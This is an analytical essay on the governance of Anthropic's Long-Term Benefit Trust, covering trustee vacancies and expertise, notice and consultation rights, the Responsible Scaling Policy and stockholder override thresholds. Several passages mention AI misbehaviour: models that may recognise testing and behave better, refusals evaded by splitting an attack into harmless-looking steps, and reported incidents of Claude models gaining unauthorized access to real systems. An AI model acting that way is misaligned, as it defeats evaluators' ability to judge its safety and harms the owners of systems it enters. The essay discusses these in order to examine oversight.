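Five trustees is a reasonable baseline because Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023 as a body "comprising five Trustees", although five is a maximum. Measured against a body of four, the shortfall would be 22 trustee-months, or about 15%. A careful search can reasonably take a few months, but nobody new joined until 18 months after Matheny's departure, and a second seat was empty for most of that time. The delay suggests that nobody felt much urgency about filling the seats.

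If the Trust Agreement sets a deadline for filling seats, the record of vacancies suggests that the deadline is very long, applies only when the Trust falls below some minimum, or was not enforced. A minimum of four or five trustees would also have been broken for long periods.

### What three trustees can do

The Trust's most important work is electing directors to Anthropic's board, and all four it has elected since 2023 joined while the Trust had only three members. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the trustees when Kreps and Reed Hastings joined, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were the trustees when Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan did. The same two groups also elected most of the new trustees.

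If decisions need a majority of the trustees then serving, two of the three could make any of these choices over the third's objection, and so decide who filled most of the board seats at one of the world's most valuable companies. A full Trust of five would need three votes for the same decision, so this rule gives a small Trust too much freedom. If the Trust Agreement instead requires a majority of all five seats, the three trustees had to be unanimous, which makes a small Trust easy to paralyze because any one of them could block an appointment.

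A small body also makes each trustee less secure. On a full Trust, a trustee up for re-election has four colleagues and could still win without the support of one of them. On a body of three, she has only two colleagues, and if she can't vote for herself, either might be able to block her re-election by withholding support.

For 22 of the 37 months, one more resignation would have left two trustees, who might have deadlocked on any decision, including the choice of a third. An illness or an unexpected job offer could therefore have stopped the Trust from electing directors when it needed to. Anthropic could copy Meta's 90-day deadline to prevent this, ideally with a court or an outside body filling the seat. Copying Meta's first step, in which the company makes the appointment, would also solve the problem, but the Trust would lose some of its independence.

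### Were any of them pushed out?

Nothing in the stated reasons for the trustees' departures suggests that Anthropic forced out a critic. Matheny left to avoid conflicts between his duties as a trustee and the policy work of RAND, the research organization he ran. Christiano took a government job overseeing AI safety. Cuéllar's move to Anthropic raises a different concern, that trustees who get along with management could be rewarded for it.

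A trustee's stated reason for leaving is weak evidence about whether they were pushed out, because a trustee who left under pressure might agree to a polite explanation. Better evidence would be a trustee describing the pressure, a dispute with management shortly before a departure, or an agreement barring someone from criticizing the company. The departures of Bahl and Robinson deserve the most attention because they left at about the same time. The reason is unclear, and the friendly farewells in a company announcement don't settle it. But both had served for more than two years in a part-time position, and it is ordinary to leave after that long.

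New jobs and conflicts of interest explain the other three departures well enough, and they will probably keep causing turnover. Anthropic wants trustees who are prominent in policy, research and public life, and such people get job offers and run organizations that deal with AI companies. Stubbs, for example, had helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to AI models, including Claude, as Connolly and Rose report in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He gave up his advisory role at Harvard less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment, but he remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. If the committee has to compare Claude with a competitor's model, he will need to stay out of the discussion or leave either the committee or the Trust.

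Turnover of this kind is innocent, but it still reduces the Trust's power. When Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, Stubbs had been a trustee for five days and Bernanke for less than four months. Shah was the only remaining trustee who had served when the Trust first elected a director. The company's executives had run it since 2021, and a new trustee who wanted to know whether they had kept an old promise would have had to ask Shah, find a written record, or take management's word for it.

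## Whether the trustees have the technical expertise

Of the nine people who have served as trustees, only Paul Christiano has made a career of technical research on AI safety. He left in April 2024, the month before the Trust's first appointee joined Anthropic's board, and nobody on the Trust had a comparable background for the next 30 months. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who became a trustee in October 2026, uses AI every day, but his research is in cosmology, not AI safety.

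The lack of AI researchers among the trustees matters less if their real job is to choose good directors, but none of the directors they have elected is an AI researcher either.

### What Anthropic promised

When it introduced the Trust, Anthropic said the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Morley and colleagues called them experts in AI and ethics. That description was generous even in 2023, when four of the five trustees ran nonprofits whose main work was not AI.

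The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists the same four fields when describing what the company intends the Trust to be. Neither document promises that every field will always have a trustee, so a gap doesn't break any published rule. Still, an investor who read that cover would reasonably expect at least one trustee to be an expert in AI safety, and none was on the day Anthropic filed it. Anthropic had described the trustees more accurately in July, when it listed their collective experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

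| Trustee | Main background | Closest promised field | Technical work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | AI safety | Research on AI safety |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy | National security | Ran a government agency that funded AI research |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health and development | Social enterprise | None known |
| Zach Robinson | Nonprofit management | Social enterprise | None known |
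| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | Social enterprise | None known |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy and defense | National security | None known |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | Public policy | None known, but has worked on AI policy |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | Public policy | None known |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics and astronomy | National security, in part | Uses AI in his research |

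Christiano had led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers, which AI companies later used for chatbots. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where one team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. With this experience, he could have identified gaps in Anthropic's safety tests.

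He had also worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and written papers with him. The trustee best able to check Anthropic's technical claims was therefore a former colleague of its chief executive. AI safety was a small field when Anthropic chose the first trustees, so anyone senior in it was likely to know the company's founders.

Stubbs has no such reported history with the founders. He is a distinguished scientist who was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Kahn notes that he is also a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. He told The Harvard Crimson that AI had "transformed" his work. He can probably follow a technical briefing better and learn the subject faster than any other trustee since Christiano.

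Schuett and colleagues favor technical, ethical and legal expertise. Stubbs gives the Trust some technical expertise, but the Trust lost its only former judge when Cuéllar left, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in law or ethics.

### What the directors know

The directors' expertise arguably matters more than the trustees', because directors make the decisions on which trustees can only advise. Jay Kreps, the first director the Trust elected, is a software engineer who helped create Kafka, a widely used system for moving data between programs. Reed Hastings has a master's degree in computer science and ran a software company before he co-founded Netflix. Both would be comfortable with technical material, but neither is known for work on AI safety, and Kreps has left the board.

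Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan were the two members of the safety and risk committee in October 2026. *Anthropic adds former Microsoft GM executive Chris Liddell to board* (2026) presents governance as Liddell's main contribution. Narasimhan is a physician-scientist who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic.

Someone who has taken that many drugs through approval knows what evidence a skeptical regulator asks for and how attached a company's own scientists can become to a product. The comparison with AI has limits, though, because an AI model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

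In October 2026, Dario Amodei was the only one of the four trustees and six directors who had made a career of AI research. If he told the board that a safeguard was adequate, the people supervising him would have to rely on other experts to check his claim, and the experts easiest to consult all work for him.

### Why Anthropic says it chose them

Anthropic has mostly explained its recent choices of trustees by referring to the parts of society that AI will affect. In 2025, it said Fontaine's appointment responded to the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. He had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress. Shah said this experience would help guide the company through AI's effects on global security.

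Shah gave a similar reason for choosing Cuéllar, saying the Trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in competition between countries. Cuéllar knew a good deal about AI policy. As Anthropic pointed out, he had led California's working group on advanced AI models with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. That was the closest any trustee came to AI safety between Christiano's departure and Stubbs's arrival, and it lasted seven months.

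Daniela Amodei expected Bernanke to help the company anticipate what AI will do to workers and economies. Shah pointed to Bernanke's record in the 2008 financial crisis and said the Trust looks for "expertise, independence, and sound judgment". Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, saw the appointment as a deliberate signal. It probably was, though executives may also listen more closely to someone so senior.

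The reasons given for Stubbs were about his character as a scientist. Kahn quotes Daniela Amodei praising his willingness to follow the evidence against the prevailing wisdom in his field, and Shah praising his leadership of large scientific projects.

These are good reasons to want such people's advice. Oddly, though, Shah never mentioned skill at finding, judging or removing directors when he explained these four appointments. He plainly knows this is the trustees' job, because he described it when Narasimhan joined the board.

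The appointments support Mowshowitz's view that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Good governance means, for example, that directors are independent and disclose their conflicts of interest, and that someone checks what management tells them. A body devoted to AI safety would also ask whether the company should train its next model at all, and would include people able to dispute the company's answer. By October 2026 the Trust had impressive people for governance but no AI safety specialist. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the dangers of AI, and a safety researcher on the Trust would be well placed to challenge that.

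Anthropic could answer that it already employs many safety researchers and has a greater need for outsiders who understand economies, wars and public health. When it announced both Fontaine and Cuéllar, it said the mix of trustees reflected AI's effects beyond technology and business. But the company's own researchers cannot be an outside check on it. A technical trustee would be useful mainly for testing what those researchers and their managers say.

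### Do trustees need to understand machine learning?

Trustees who elect directors have to find people who will read the evidence carefully and stand up to a popular chief executive. They don't have to decide whether a model is safe, just as hospital trustees don't have to be surgeons to appoint a chief executive. A machine learning researcher may be no better than a diplomat at recognizing good directors, and might be worse if she preferred candidates who shared her theories.

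Specialists can also be badly wrong about their own subject. Bernanke was a leading scholar of financial crises when he told Congress in March 2007 that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. AI safety researchers disagree about questions as basic as how likely a catastrophe is. If the Trust had one specialist and four generalists, the generalists might defer to her without being able to tell when she was wrong.

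This is a good argument about choosing directors, but it works less well for deciding whether to keep them. Generalists can interview a candidate, study his career and ask several experts about him. Once he is on the board, the trustees need to know whether he is doing the job well. Suppose he votes to release a model because management says the safeguards are adequate, and nothing goes wrong for six months. The safeguards may have worked, or the company may have been lucky. A trustee without technical knowledge could find out whether he asked questions before he voted, but would struggle to tell whether they were the right ones.

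The Trust's appointments also don't show that generalist trustees have made up for their lack of technical expertise by choosing directors who have it. The Trust announced all four of its directors after Christiano had left, and none is an AI researcher. Trustees don't need technical knowledge to notice that a board lacks one, so they may have decided that other skills mattered more, or failed to find a candidate without conflicts of interest, but four appointments are too few to tell which.

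### Spotting a weak safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose Anthropic's safety case for a new model relies on the claim that the model won't help with cyberattacks, and the evidence is that it refused in all 100 tests.

Any sensible trustee could ask who designed the tests and whether anyone at the company disagreed with the conclusion. Trustees used to statistics, such as Bernanke and Stubbs, should also notice that 100 tests are too few. A model that helped an attacker once in every 1,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance of passing all 100. If people made a million such attempts a day, it would help about 1,000 times. Stubbs has written about the related difficulty of making AI-assisted research reproducible when models can give different answers to the same question.

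A safety researcher would also worry that the testers may have made only clumsy requests, when a determined attacker would spend weeks looking for a way around the refusals. The model might refuse to plan an attack but carry one out if someone split it into harmless-looking steps. It might also have recognized that it was being tested.

An intelligent outsider could learn to raise all of these points in a few days, but judging the answers is much harder. If management said it had looked for signs that the model recognized it was being tested and found none, a generalist would probably feel reassured, while a specialist would ask how the company had looked and whether its method could have detected such signs.

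On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The trustees at the time were experts in global health, national security, economics and law. They were well equipped to ask who was responsible and how soon the company had told those affected, but poorly equipped to judge whether the fault lay in the models themselves or in how people had set them up. The answer affects how worried the board should be about the next model.

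### What advisers can supply

Outside experts can supply much of this missing expertise. Anthropic planned to work with METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, on an independent review of the incidents. METR grew out of the testing team at Christiano's research center, so the trustees could benefit from the kind of knowledge he had without him being a trustee.

Bernanke has seen this done on a much larger scale. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other regulators tested whether 19 large banks could survive a deeper recession. Their staff challenged the banks' estimates of their own losses and concluded that ten of the banks together needed about $75 billion more capital. Bernanke did not have to read the loan files himself, but he had a large staff, legal access to the banks' records, and enough knowledge of economics to question what his staff told him. Trustees who relied on advisers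 would need some version of all three.

Advisers also tend to answer the questions clients ask, so a client who knows little may never hear about the most serious problem. If an adviser and Anthropic's researchers disagree, the trustees still have to decide whom to believe. Many of the people who know most about Anthropic's models also have ties to the company. The Harvard Crimson reports that the astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner, who succeeded Stubbs as Harvard's adviser on AI, had just spent a year on leave working with Anthropic. Stubbs could learn a lot from Finkbeiner but could hardly treat his opinion as independent.

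A specialist trustee would make advisers more useful by telling the other trustees whom to hire and which answers were evasive. The Trust still had an empty seat in late October 2026, and an AI safety researcher would be the obvious choice for it. The search would be difficult because many of the best candidates have worked for an AI company, own stock in one or depend on grants from people close to one. Universities and government testing institutes are probably the best places to look.

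If the trustees could find only one suitable person, they should probably make her a director rather than a trustee. Kreps's seat on the board was also empty that October. A researcher in that seat could join the safety and risk committee, examine the evidence before a release and vote on it. A trustee can't do any of these things.

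## What the Trust is told and what help it has

Anthropic must warn the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a powerful model to another company. Its safety policy has also required the company to show them why it thinks a new model is safe to release, and to consult them about changes to the policy. None of these rules lets the trustees block a decision. Outsiders also can't easily tell what the trustees do with the information, because nearly everything public about their work comes from Anthropic's announcements.

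### Notice, consultation and consent

A company that owes someone notice only has to tell them what it plans to do. If it has to consult them, it must ask for their views while it can still change its plans. If it needs their consent, it can't go ahead unless they agree.

| | What Anthropic must do | If the trustees object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell them beforehand | It can go ahead | Transferring a sufficiently capable model |
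| Consultation | Ask for their views and consider them | It can go ahead | Changing its safety policy, under the October 2024 version |
| Consent | Get their agreement | It must stop | Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary stock, under the charter before the listing |

### What the charter covers

In 2023 Anthropic described the notice requirements as "protective provisions" of the Class T stock, a phrase that investors normally use for vetoes.

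loops gives two examples from the charter in force shortly before the stock market listing. Anthropic had to notify the Trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model, and before a majority of its shares changed hands. These were only examples, and the broader description by Morley and colleagues, which covers board actions that may materially affect the business, suggests that the full list was longer. Neither account gives the number of days' notice or the consequence of failing to give it, and the value of the right depends heavily on both.

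Delaware courts can treat an act that violates a company's charter as void. This is a strong remedy for improperly issued stock, because a court can cancel the shares. It would help much less after a transfer of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because the recipient could copy them in hours and nobody could be sure of getting every copy back. The trustees could ask a court to hold up the transfer until Anthropic gave proper notice, but only if they found out in time, and the main danger of a missed notice is that they wouldn't.

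The definitions of "transfer" and "sufficiently capable" also matter. Amazon and Google already offer Claude through their cloud services. If that counted as a transfer, the trustees would receive a notice with every major release and might stop reading the notices closely. If it didn't, Anthropic might be able to put a dangerous model on another company's computers without notifying the trustees. "Sufficiently capable" is also hard to define, because a threshold based on the computing power used in training, for example, would miss a model that reached the same abilities with less.

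The notice about shares has probably lost most of its value now that Anthropic is a public company, because the trustees could learn of a takeover from the news. Anyone who buys more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock normally has to disclose it within days, and a public offer to buy out stockholders has to stay open for at least 20 business days. No such rule makes a company announce that it is handing over a model, so notice of a handover is still useful, provided the new charter kept that requirement.

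AI Lab Watch's author found the Class T provisions on about five pages of the 2023 charter but admitted he probably wouldn't notice a well-hidden loophole. A corporate lawyer with no ties to Anthropic could check the current version in an afternoon.

### Other ways to see the company's records

The Trust has another source of information that doesn't depend on Anthropic's charter. Delaware law lets any stockholder inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, and the Trust is a stockholder even though its share earns nothing. The records include board meeting minutes and the materials directors received before making a decision. Schuett and colleagues thought an ethics board might never be able to get these records.

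The trustees would have to specify which records they wanted and why. Delaware courts have accepted that a stockholder may investigate whether a director is fit to serve, but they expect some evidence of a problem first. Trustees who want the minutes to find out whether there is a problem may not have that evidence. The company has five business days to respond before the stockholder can sue, and a contested case can last for months. The Trust may also have agreed by contract to limit this right, as investors in private companies often do.

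Directors can get information much faster, because they can see almost any company record they need for their work. Whether they could share it with the trustees is less certain. Delaware courts have sometimes allowed a director to share confidential information with the investor who put him on the board, when everyone understood that he represented the investor. Class T directors serve the whole company, so a court might not extend that reasoning to the trustees. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the Trust Agreement.

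The listing shouldn't prevent any of this. Federal rules limit what a listed company can tell selected people before it tells the market, but the company can still share information with someone who agrees to keep it confidential.

The Trust Agreement is the natural place for a broader right to documents, meetings and staff. If it gave the trustees a right to request whatever is reasonable for the Trust's purpose, Anthropic would decide, at least at first, what was reasonable. A right to receive specified records on specified dates, such as board minutes within a week of each meeting, would be much better for the trustees. They wouldn't have to know what to ask for, or risk seeming to accuse someone by asking.

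### A model transfer, step by step

Suppose Anthropic plans to give a foreign cloud company a copy of its best model, which that company would run on its own servers. The charter requires notice. The ten-day notice period in this example is invented, as are the other details in the table.

| Days before the transfer | Event | What the trustees know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Executives begin negotiations | Probably nothing |
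| 30 | Anthropic's security staff find two serious weaknesses in the cloud company's defenses | Nothing, unless somebody tells them |
| 10 | Anthropic sends the notice | The model, the recipient and the date |
| 9 | The trustees ask management for the security report | No more than before |
| 5 | Management sends a summary | That staff had concerns, but not how serious they were |
| 3 | A Trust-elected director reads the full report and asks for a board meeting | The details, if the director can share them |
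| 0 | The cloud company copies the weights | Everything they need, too late |

In this example, Anthropic did what the charter requires, but the trustees still nearly missed the most important fact. Dario and Daniela Amodei, as executives, could have known about the weaknesses for almost three weeks before the trustees heard of the deal. If the trustees had used their stockholder rights to formally demand the report on day 9, Anthropic wouldn't have had to answer until about day 2.

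The trustees' best chance of stopping the transfer is to call the directors they elected as soon as the notice arrives. On a full board, those four directors could block it together. The trustees could not realistically replace a director who disagreed with them within ten days. If the directors let the deal go ahead, the trustees could put their objections in writing or resign, but neither would get the weights back.

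With 30 days' notice, the trustees could hire a security firm to examine the cloud company's defenses and give the directors time to read its findings. The notice period would rarely delay Anthropic much, because such a deal takes months to negotiate anyway. Anthropic would need an exception for emergencies, such as moving a model to safer servers during a cyberattack. The contents of the notice matter almost as much as its length. If Anthropic had been required to attach all internal security assessments, the trustees would have received the report on day 10.

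Even people with much more authority than the trustees may get late notice. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the company's board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic more often takes risks by releasing models itself than by transferring them to others, and a notice about transfers may not cover releases. The Responsible Scaling Policy has filled some of this gap. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision with the board and the Trust, along with their report on the model's capabilities and any comments from internal and external experts.

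This was better than notice alone because the trustees also received the evidence. But they received it after management had decided, and the policy specified only that they should have it before the company moved forward, which could mean a month before a release or the evening before. Anthropic's public report on a single model can exceed 100 pages, so an evening would not be enough for a trustee with another job.

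Under the same version, staff who thought Anthropic was breaking the policy could report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to board members. A similar route to the trustees would have been useful, because they are further from management than any executive director.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangers. It has since relied more on risk reports, its published assessments of the dangers from its models. *The Filing*, an anonymous 2026 blog post on thesythesis.ai, reports that the Trust can request an external review of these reports. The post is weak evidence for an important power, and the policy itself should be the authority on it.

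If the blog is right, this may be the trustees' most useful source of information, because it would come from someone other than management. Its value would depend on who picks the reviewer, whether the reviewer sees the parts Anthropic keeps out of the public version, and whether Anthropic must wait for the review before releasing a model. A review that arrives three months after a release could still improve the next release.

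Any right the trustees have under this policy is less secure than a right in the charter. The board could change the policy after only consulting the trustees, so it could also have removed their right to see the evidence or its duty to consult them about later changes. Changing the charter normally takes a stockholder vote as well as board approval. The strongest arrangement would put the trustees' basic information rights in the charter and leave technical details, which need frequent updating, in the policy.

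### Money, staff and advisers

Delaware law generally lets trustees hire lawyers and other advisers and pay them from the trust's property. This Trust's share pays no dividends, so the money would probably have to come from Anthropic.

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (17 November 2026) describes the Trust's votes but not any budget, staff or right to advisers. This is unsurprising for a cover page, and the Trust Agreement may well provide for all three. The administrative trustee's powers are too narrow to help the Trust much.

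The trustees' most urgent need is probably an independent lawyer. If they thought the company had failed to give a required notice, they could not reasonably ask Wilson Sonsini whether to sue, because it helped design the Trust as Anthropic's counsel. They would also need to hire their own lawyer without management's approval, or management could end the dispute by refusing to pay the legal fees.

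Technical staff would be next. Two full-time researchers could read the evidence for each release, talk to the people who ran the tests and tell the trustees which questions management had avoided. Employees on loan from Anthropic would already know the models and have access to them, but they would later return to managers who decide their pay and promotions. They might describe a flaw in a colleague's safety test more gently than an outsider would.

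If two researchers, a lawyer and occasional outside testing cost $5 million a year, a single payment of $100 million would cover 20 years, even without interest. That payment would be about 0.1% of what the stock offering raised. Meta committed $130 million to the trust behind its Oversight Board in 2019, and Anthropic can afford to pay a similar sum in advance.

If the Trust had a large staff, more people could leak a model's weaknesses, and Anthropic's employees may speak less openly if every draft might reach a separate office of investigators. A team of three or four shouldn't add much to either problem, especially if its members sign the same confidentiality agreements as Anthropic's employees.

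The trustees will probably need more help than they did before Anthropic went public. Kahn expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's governance, and quarterly results give management a reason every quarter to hurry a release.

### What the trustees have said

Anthropic's announcements of new trustees contain most of what trustees have said publicly about their role. In the 2025 announcement of Richard Fontaine's appointment, Neil Buddy Shah said that the Trust "continues to mature". When Zach Robinson left in January 2026, Anthropic's announcement included a statement from him on the company's commitment to safety. Robinson's opinion deserves some weight because he had been a trustee for more than two years, but a departing trustee is unlikely to criticize the company in its own announcement.

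In July, when Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment to the Trust, it called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Bernanke said that how AI turns out will depend partly on the institutions people build around it. He had only just joined, so he could not have said much about how well the Trust worked.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* gives the trustees more room to comment. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The company's self-assessment fills 12 pages, followed by two pages of commentary from the trustees. A regular place to comment is useful because readers would notice a sudden change in tone or a refusal to contribute.

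The existence of the commentary shows only that the trustees agreed to put their views in the report. It would be good evidence of oversight if it named a claim they had checked against another source, a document they had asked for, or advice that management had rejected. Even then, readers couldn't compare the text Anthropic publishes with earlier drafts. The trustees would be more credible if they also published on their own, as Meta's Oversight Board does with its decisions.

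If the consultation rule from 2024 was still in force, Anthropic had to ask the trustees for their views before it changed its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause. The trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had been in office for about a month. thesythesis.ai criticizes the Trust for its silence on the change. The trustees may have supported it, opposed it in private and lost, or had too little time to form an opinion. Anthropic could publish the date on which it consulted them and a short summary of their advice without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

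The charter's list of planned actions that require advance notice doesn't cover accidents, such as the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The trustees need a rule that management must tell them about a serious incident within, say, 48 hours of discovering it. There is no public account of when the trustees learned about the break-ins or what they asked. Cuéllar, who was still a trustee, may already have been discussing his new job with the managers he was supposed to question.

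## How stockholders can override the Trust

Anthropic set up the Trust so that stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Under a charter from before the company went public, this seems to have required either the agreement of several groups of founders and investors or a vote of up to 85%. Since the stock market listing, outside investors can't outvote the founders on matters put to stockholders generally, so people inside the company probably hold most of the power to override the Trust.

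### Why the designers wanted a failsafe

Trustees choose their own successors, and no outsider can vote them out. If all five came to believe that Anthropic should serve only one government, and elected four directors who agreed, stockholders could sue. But a judge would consider whether the trustees had broken the Trust's rules, not whether their plan was foolish. A failsafe would let someone stop the plan even if it broke no rules.

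Anthropic's own argument in 2023 was more about design faults it expected to find as it gained experience. It thought it would make most changes by agreement with the trustees and keep the failsafe in reserve.

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make an amendment. The trustees could agree on it with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, which happened in November 2024. That time limit makes sense, because trustees with that power could choose directors who would approve whatever they proposed. A supermajority of stockholders could also make the amendment alone.

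The same routes applied to the Trust Agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. This should have stopped anyone from getting around a strict rule in one document by amending another.

The required supermajority was to grow over time. Anthropic reasoned that it would have less need to correct the design later, while the stakes would be higher. A rising threshold makes sense if the main danger is that the company will abandon the Trust when a dispute becomes expensive. It makes less sense if the main danger is the trustees themselves, because their mistakes would become harder to undo as their growing power made those mistakes more harmful.

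The company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust in court, which is different from overriding it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, at first suspected that this right was a loophole. He later updated his analysis of the charter to say that an independent person had told him it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its rules, though he hadn't verified this. We think his suspicion was partly justified. The trustees' duties include making sure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, so an investor could argue that trustees who ignored profit altogether had broken the rules.

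### When the terms were secret

In 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large a supermajority stockholders needed to override the Trust. It might have been 60% or 95%, and a few large investors might have held enough stock to reach it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published in 2024, Stein-Perlman argued that the public facts were consistent with trustees losing their powers if they did anything stockholders disliked, though he did not claim to know that this was so.

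He asked Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the Trust, promise to announce any changes, and explain what the trustees had been doing. He suggested that an auditor could read the Trust Agreement and publish an opinion if the company didn't want to release all of it. He objected to the secrecy, and said he wasn't arguing for the strongest possible Trust, since some other group might reasonably have power over it.

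Stein-Perlman saw almost no way that publishing the percentage could hurt Anthropic unless it was embarrassing, so he took the company's silence as a sign that the terms were weak. The silence is some evidence of this, but not much, because private companies routinely keep agreements with their investors confidential.

One reader replied that few boards are very effective and that outsiders should expect little of a new one without strong evidence. Another pointed out that a structure can fail because of its design or how people use it. Publishing the agreement would have helped outsiders judge only the design, but Anthropic could have done it quickly.

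Anthropic published the Trust Agreement on 26 October 2026, just over three years after it introduced the Trust. Until then, the public did not know how easily stockholders could overrule the trustees, though the trustees presumably did because they could read the agreement. The published version had to suit a company about to list its stock, and it may differ from the one that governed the trustees in 2024.

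### The thresholds in the earlier charter

Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware in 2024 and quoted its "Transfer Approval Threshold" on AI Lab Watch. He understood the threshold as the stockholder vote needed to change the charter's provisions on the Trust. The charter offered two ways to meet it and made both harder, on the whole, from November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

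| Way to reach the threshold | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A stock and a majority of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| All votes together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

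Non-voting preferred stock did not count toward either way of overriding the Trust, and the combined vote also excluded the Trust's own Class T stock. Anthropic said in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so their stock did not count toward any supermajority. The Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, did not count either.

With these exclusions, a given percentage of the votes can represent a much smaller percentage of the company's stock. If investors who hold 40% of the stock can't vote, 75% of the votes represents only 45% of the stock.

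The group-by-group test could be even easier to meet. Suppose there are 1,000 votes. The founders have 300, employees and other holders of common stock have 200, Series A investors have 100, and later investors with voting preferred stock have 400. These numbers are hypothetical because outsiders couldn't work out the real holdings.

Before November 2025, passing the group test would take 151 votes from the founders, 51 from the Series A investors and 201 from the later investors, a total of 403, or about 40% of all votes. From November 2025, it would take 225, 50 and 300 votes from the same groups, a total of 575. Employees' votes don't count in this test. Passing the combined test would take 750 votes before November 2025 and 850 from then on.

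So until November 2025 a minority of the votes could have been enough, if they came from the right stockholders. Stein-Perlman had good reason to call it odd and misleading if this was what Anthropic meant by "sufficiently large supermajorities". Oddly, the requirement for the Series A investors then became very slightly weaker, changing from a majority (more than 50%) to at least 50%.

The group test also protected the founders more than the percentages suggest. If the seven founders had equal holdings, a majority would require four of them and 75% would require six. In the example, the founders could also block the combined test, because everyone else has only 700 votes. Outside investors would therefore have needed support from at least some founders to override the trustees, even before the listing.

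Stein-Perlman later came to think the threshold was reasonable, but he remained unsure who held the voting stock and how easily the company could create more of it.

Issuing new stock could allow a change to pass that would otherwise fail. Suppose that in 2026 the Series A investors refuse to support a change, so it can't pass the group test, and employees with another 100 votes also refuse. The change has 800 of 1,000 votes and needs 850, or 85%. If the board then issues new stock with 400 votes to an investor who supports the change, it has 1,200 of 1,400 votes, or 85.7%, and passes.

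The Trust might not have heard about the new stock in time. The charter gave it five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half the voting power. The friendly investor in the example gets only 29%, which is too little to require notice. Stein-Perlman wished the notice requirement began at 2%, though he said he didn't know how much trouble that would cause the company.

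### The directors' vote

Stein-Perlman found that the charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve changes to its provisions on the Trust. He thought this would protect the Trust very well from charter amendments once it had elected three of the five directors. Four directors would have had to approve a change, including at least two elected by the Trust.

The protection was much weaker while the trustees left seats empty. From May 2024 to May 2025, Jay Kreps was the Trust's only director on a board of four, and the other three made up exactly 75% of the board. They could have approved a change to the Trust without his vote if the rule counted only directors in office, but would have needed it if the rule counted all five authorized seats.

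With all seven seats filled, as they were for a few weeks in 2026, the same rule would require six votes, so at least three of the four Trust-elected directors would have to agree to reduce the Trust's powers. By using their power to elect those directors, the trustees would also have been protecting the Trust.

The condition applied to changes in the charter, but not necessarily to changes in the Trust Agreement, a contract that could have its own amendment rules. This weakness worried Stein-Perlman most after he read the charter.

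### An override that was not in the charter

By 7 October 2026, loops could find nothing in Anthropic's current charter that let other stockholders override the Trust. Anthropic may have removed an override after 2024, or the charter Stein-Perlman read may never have contained one. He had noticed two clauses that seemed to conflict with his main reading. Under these, the Class T stock would exist until the Trust decided to convert it, and Anthropic couldn't take power from the Trust while that stock existed. If those clauses prevailed, stockholders needed the Trust's consent in addition to the 75% and 85% votes, so they could not have used those votes to overrule it.

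Stein-Perlman said this interpretation "seems crazy" and set it aside. It looks more plausible now because loops found that the October 2026 charter also required the Trust's consent to convert its stock. But it is hard to reconcile with the account by Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the documents and said the charter shared the supermajority route.

The override is most likely in the Trust Agreement, as loops concluded. Although a charter can protect the Trust, as a stockholder, from other stockholders, it can't protect the trustees from changes to the agreement that created their positions. If that agreement let a supermajority of stockholders rewrite it, they could replace the trustees or require them to give up the Trust's share. The new trustees could then give any "consent" the charter required from the Trust. Unlike a charter amendment, this kind of override might not need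 any director's vote.

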